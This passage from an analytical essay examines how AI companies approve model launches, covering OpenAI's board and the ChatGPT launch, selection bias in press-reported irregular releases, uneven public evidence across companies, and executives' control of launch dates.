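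Altman's own account points the other way. He said in 2025 that he had expected ChatGPT to go well from the start, and that he had "forced" people to ship it when they thought it wasn't ready. The claim needs corroboration, because a chief executive has an obvious reason to remember backing the product that made his company famous. If it is true, it weakens his excuse for not telling the directors. It would also be direct evidence of his real authority, although the staff who objected may have been worried about ChatGPT's quality rather than its safety.

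**No published rule required it.** OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework came out a year after the launch. Altman proposed bylaws in 2015 that would have required the board's consent only for dangerous technology. There is no evidence that OpenAI adopted them, and few people would have called a chat version of GPT-3.5 dangerous. The DSB already existed, but these accounts of the launch don't mention whether it reviewed ChatGPT.

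Directors also have general duties. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk's side, said that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its main tasks (Piedmont Exedra). By that standard, OpenAI's directors didn't particularly need to approve ChatGPT, but they needed enough information to judge how Altman was running the company. Schizer said a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's side was paying him, but his description of a board's role is conventional.

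Most likely, Altman did not tell the outside directors the launch date, no rule obliged him to, and he and most of his staff thought the launch was minor. Toner would answer that this misses her point. In the interview that Quartz reported, she said that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for an individual case, and that the four directors who fired him had lost trust in him over years. It is reasonable to judge a chief executive by a pattern of incidents, but ChatGPT's launch is then weak evidence without the other incidents.

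The board lacked what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over ChatGPT's launch, whether Altman hid the launch or just thought it too small to mention. His messages from that month would be the best evidence of which it was.

### How selection distorts the record

The cases in the table became public because someone complained, sued, leaked information or wanted credit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies make 40 launches and 10 are irregular, meaning that someone skipped or rushed a review or gave false information about it. Suppose also that the press reports the inside story of half the irregular launches, because angry employees talk and conflict makes a good story, but of only 5% of the others.

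| Launches (invented numbers) | Irregular | Ordinary | Total | Share irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the press | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 77% |
| Not covered | 5 | 28.5 | 33.5 | 15% |
| All | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |

(One and a half launches is an average over many such sets of 40.) A careful reader who follows every story would conclude that about three launches in four are irregular, although the true figure is one in four. No reporter has to exaggerate for this to happen. If *p* is the true share of irregular launches, *a* the chance that the press covers an irregular one and *b* the chance that it covers an ordinary one, then

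share of covered launches that are irregular = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With these numbers, the result is 0.125 / 0.1625, or 77%. The error comes from the ratio of *a* to *b*. When irregular launches are ten times as likely to be covered, the odds that a covered launch is irregular are ten times the true odds, or 10 to 3 instead of 1 to 3.

It is just as easy to underestimate the share of irregular launches. Someone who counts the 5 known cases and assumes that the other 35 launches were fine will get 12.5%, half the true figure, because 5 more irregular launches stayed hidden. If the press found only a fifth of irregular launches, the same 5 known cases would mean that 25 of the 40 were irregular. Nobody knows what share of AI companies' irregular launches the press finds, but it probably falls when the companies settle lawsuits, restrict internal discussion or dismiss employees who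 talk to outsiders.

Collections of known cases have the same problem. The "OpenAI Files", compiled by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, was billed as the most comprehensive collection of "documented concerns" about the company. Nolan (2025) writes in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. The collection is a useful index, but it leaves out launches that caused no concerns, so its length is little guide to how often launches go wrong.

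The GPT-4o updates give a rough idea of how much evidence is missing. OpenAI counted five major updates in about a year, but the public has a detailed account of the internal argument over only one, the update the company withdrew. A researcher could get a more representative sample by starting from a complete list, such as every model and major update that three companies released in 2026, and then looking for evidence about each. Outsiders could do this now for the dates of system cards, but they would find almost nothing about approvals for most of the releases.

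The documented launches therefore show that hurried and skipped reviews happen, and roughly how, but they are no basis for calling such launches typical.

### How much is known about each company

Companies also differ greatly in how likely an irregular launch is to become public, so ranking them by known lapses would mostly reflect how much outsiders have seen of each one.

| Company | Best inside evidence about releases | What is missing |
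|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sworn testimony, a detailed postmortem and interviews with dozens of staff | The SAG's advice on particular launches and the DSB's minutes |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Press reports and a recording about Bard in 2023 | Who approved any Gemini model, and after what debate |
| Anthropic | Its own reports, outside reviews and a leaked draft | Internal disagreement over a particular launch |
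| Meta | Leaked chatbot rules and documents from New Mexico's lawsuit | How it reviews the models themselves |
| xAI | A staff waiver, former employees' accounts and published instructions for Grok | Who approved changes, and on what evidence |
| DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers | Mostly what they publish with their models | Nearly everything about how they decide |

Google is the most striking case among the American companies because it is a leading developer, yet the best evidence about its decisions concerns a chatbot that a part of the company separate from DeepMind released in 2023. The limited evidence could reflect either secrecy or a lack of scandal.

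More is public about Anthropic's reasoning than any other company's, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from outsiders it gave access. To its credit, Anthropic has disclosed its own lapses and let METR criticise its reports. But outsiders still have nothing like Murati's deposition or a leaked argument over a launch date to compare with its account.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could also have produced evidence about xAI. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the questioning. But xAI was not a defendant, and the former employees' accounts and the waiver that The Washington Post obtained remain better evidence about Grok.

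Less is known about the Chinese developers than about any others. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so outsiders can test it as thoroughly as they like, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company had reported no tests for biological or chemical dangers. American courts and congressional committees, which have produced much of the evidence about OpenAI, have little power to obtain a Chinese company's internal messages. The absence of complaints about launches in China is almost no evidence of how the companies behaved, because complaints would be unlikely to reach foreign readers in any case.

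OpenAI dominates the record largely because of its legal fight with Musk. *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reports that the court unsealed thousands of pages before the trial, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The trial also made public Brockman's private journal and the founders' text messages, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk sued over money and control, and the evidence about launches came out incidentally. OpenAI would therefore dominate the record even if it had rushed no more launches than its rivals, though it may well have rushed more.

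The same lawsuit shows why so many of the detailed cases are old. Five of the eleven in the table happened before OpenAI or Google had published any safety framework. Sworn evidence about the 2022 and 2023 launches became public in 2026, about three years later. With the same delay, similar evidence about the 2026 launches would arrive around 2029. Until then, outsiders depend mainly on the companies for information about recent cases.

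This makes it hard to tell whether practice has improved. The newest cases in the table, GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview, make the companies look more careful than the older ones do. The companies have probably become more careful, but the sources have probably also changed, from aggrieved insiders to corporate announcements. The older cases are still somewhat relevant, since Altman still runs OpenAI and makes the final decision. But most of them happened before the SAG was reviewing models under a published framework, so they can't show how well it works.

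### The companies' best reply

Companies can reply that outsiders should look at what happens before the final approval meeting. If testers find a problem, developers usually fix it by then, so the people at the meeting see a model that is ready and approve it. Approval can therefore look automatic even when the review worked.

In a made-up example, a company tests 20 models and finds serious problems in 8. Developers fix 7 of them before the final meeting, and leaders hold back the eighth. The company has approved 19 of 20 models, or 95%, although the review changed the outcome for 8, or 40%. A second company, whose review is purely ceremonial, would approve all 20. An outsider who saw only the approval rates could hardly tell the two companies apart. Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting how often superiors overrule subordinates also applies to counting approvals.

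Some evidence supports this reply. OpenAI changed how its GPT-6.2 models refuse dangerous requests after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 before offering it to everyone, and delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet while staff studied a worrying result. The accusation about the three GPT-4 features, if true, also supports the reply, because it means the committee approved only one of them and was not approving everything submitted to it. This evidence is useful because it comes from OpenAI's critics, who had no wish to help the company's case.

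An OpenAI engineering manager told The Pragmatic Engineer, in *Inside OpenAI*, that ChatGPT shipped quickly because it was set up like a small independent startup and worked closely with the research side. Engineers in such a team can fix a problem as soon as a researcher notices it, long before any formal meeting. But they may also want to launch, and if the team decided to leave a problem unfixed, outsiders would see no trace of it.

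Several witnesses at the trial, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", rejected the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026). OpenAI's staff are well placed to know about fixes that outsiders never see, but their general assurances are weaker evidence than one dated test result followed by a change to the model.

The reply fails for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released despite its testers' doubts. It works only partly for the original GPT-4o. Because OpenAI had a fallback plan, the tests could have changed which version people got, but probably not the launch date.

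Companies could offer much stronger evidence that reviews change their models by publishing the main differences between the first version sent to reviewers and the released version, with the date of each finding that led to a change. This would name no one and reveal few commercial secrets. METR and other evaluators with access to internal records could check a sample. If most changes followed from reviewers' findings, a high approval rate would no longer look suspicious.

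### Executives and launch dates

There is good evidence that executives hold the real authority at OpenAI and Meta, but OpenAI's written rules roughly give them that authority. OpenAI's executives would be departing from the rules only if they ignored required reviews or misreported the results. The evidence that they did so consists of the disputed accounts about GPT-4 Turbo and the three GPT-4 features, both from before the current framework.

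Executives may also control less than their titles suggest. Murati testified that after Altman returned in 2023, he was slow to make decisions, avoided some controversial ones and told people what they wanted to hear. She was a critic and a rival by the time of the trial, but her complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that he personally decides every launch. If leaders put off hard choices, product teams will make many of them by default, much as Aghion and Tirole predict for an overloaded principal. The April 2025 update looks more like a product team's default decision than an order from the top, since no account names anyone who insisted on it.

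A launch date can limit what reviewers learn, even though the company could move it. The best evidence is the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, for which OpenAI's leaders had reportedly set the date before testing began. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same order of events in his Senate testimony.

Companies do sometimes change their release plans, however. Meta postponed its Avocado model by at least two months, apparently because it performed worse than its rivals, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developer conference. If companies regularly delayed models for weak results but seldom for equally clear safety problems, that would be strong evidence of what their leaders care about most. But far too few delays are publicly known to compare the two, and companies have more reason to publicise the delays they made for safety.
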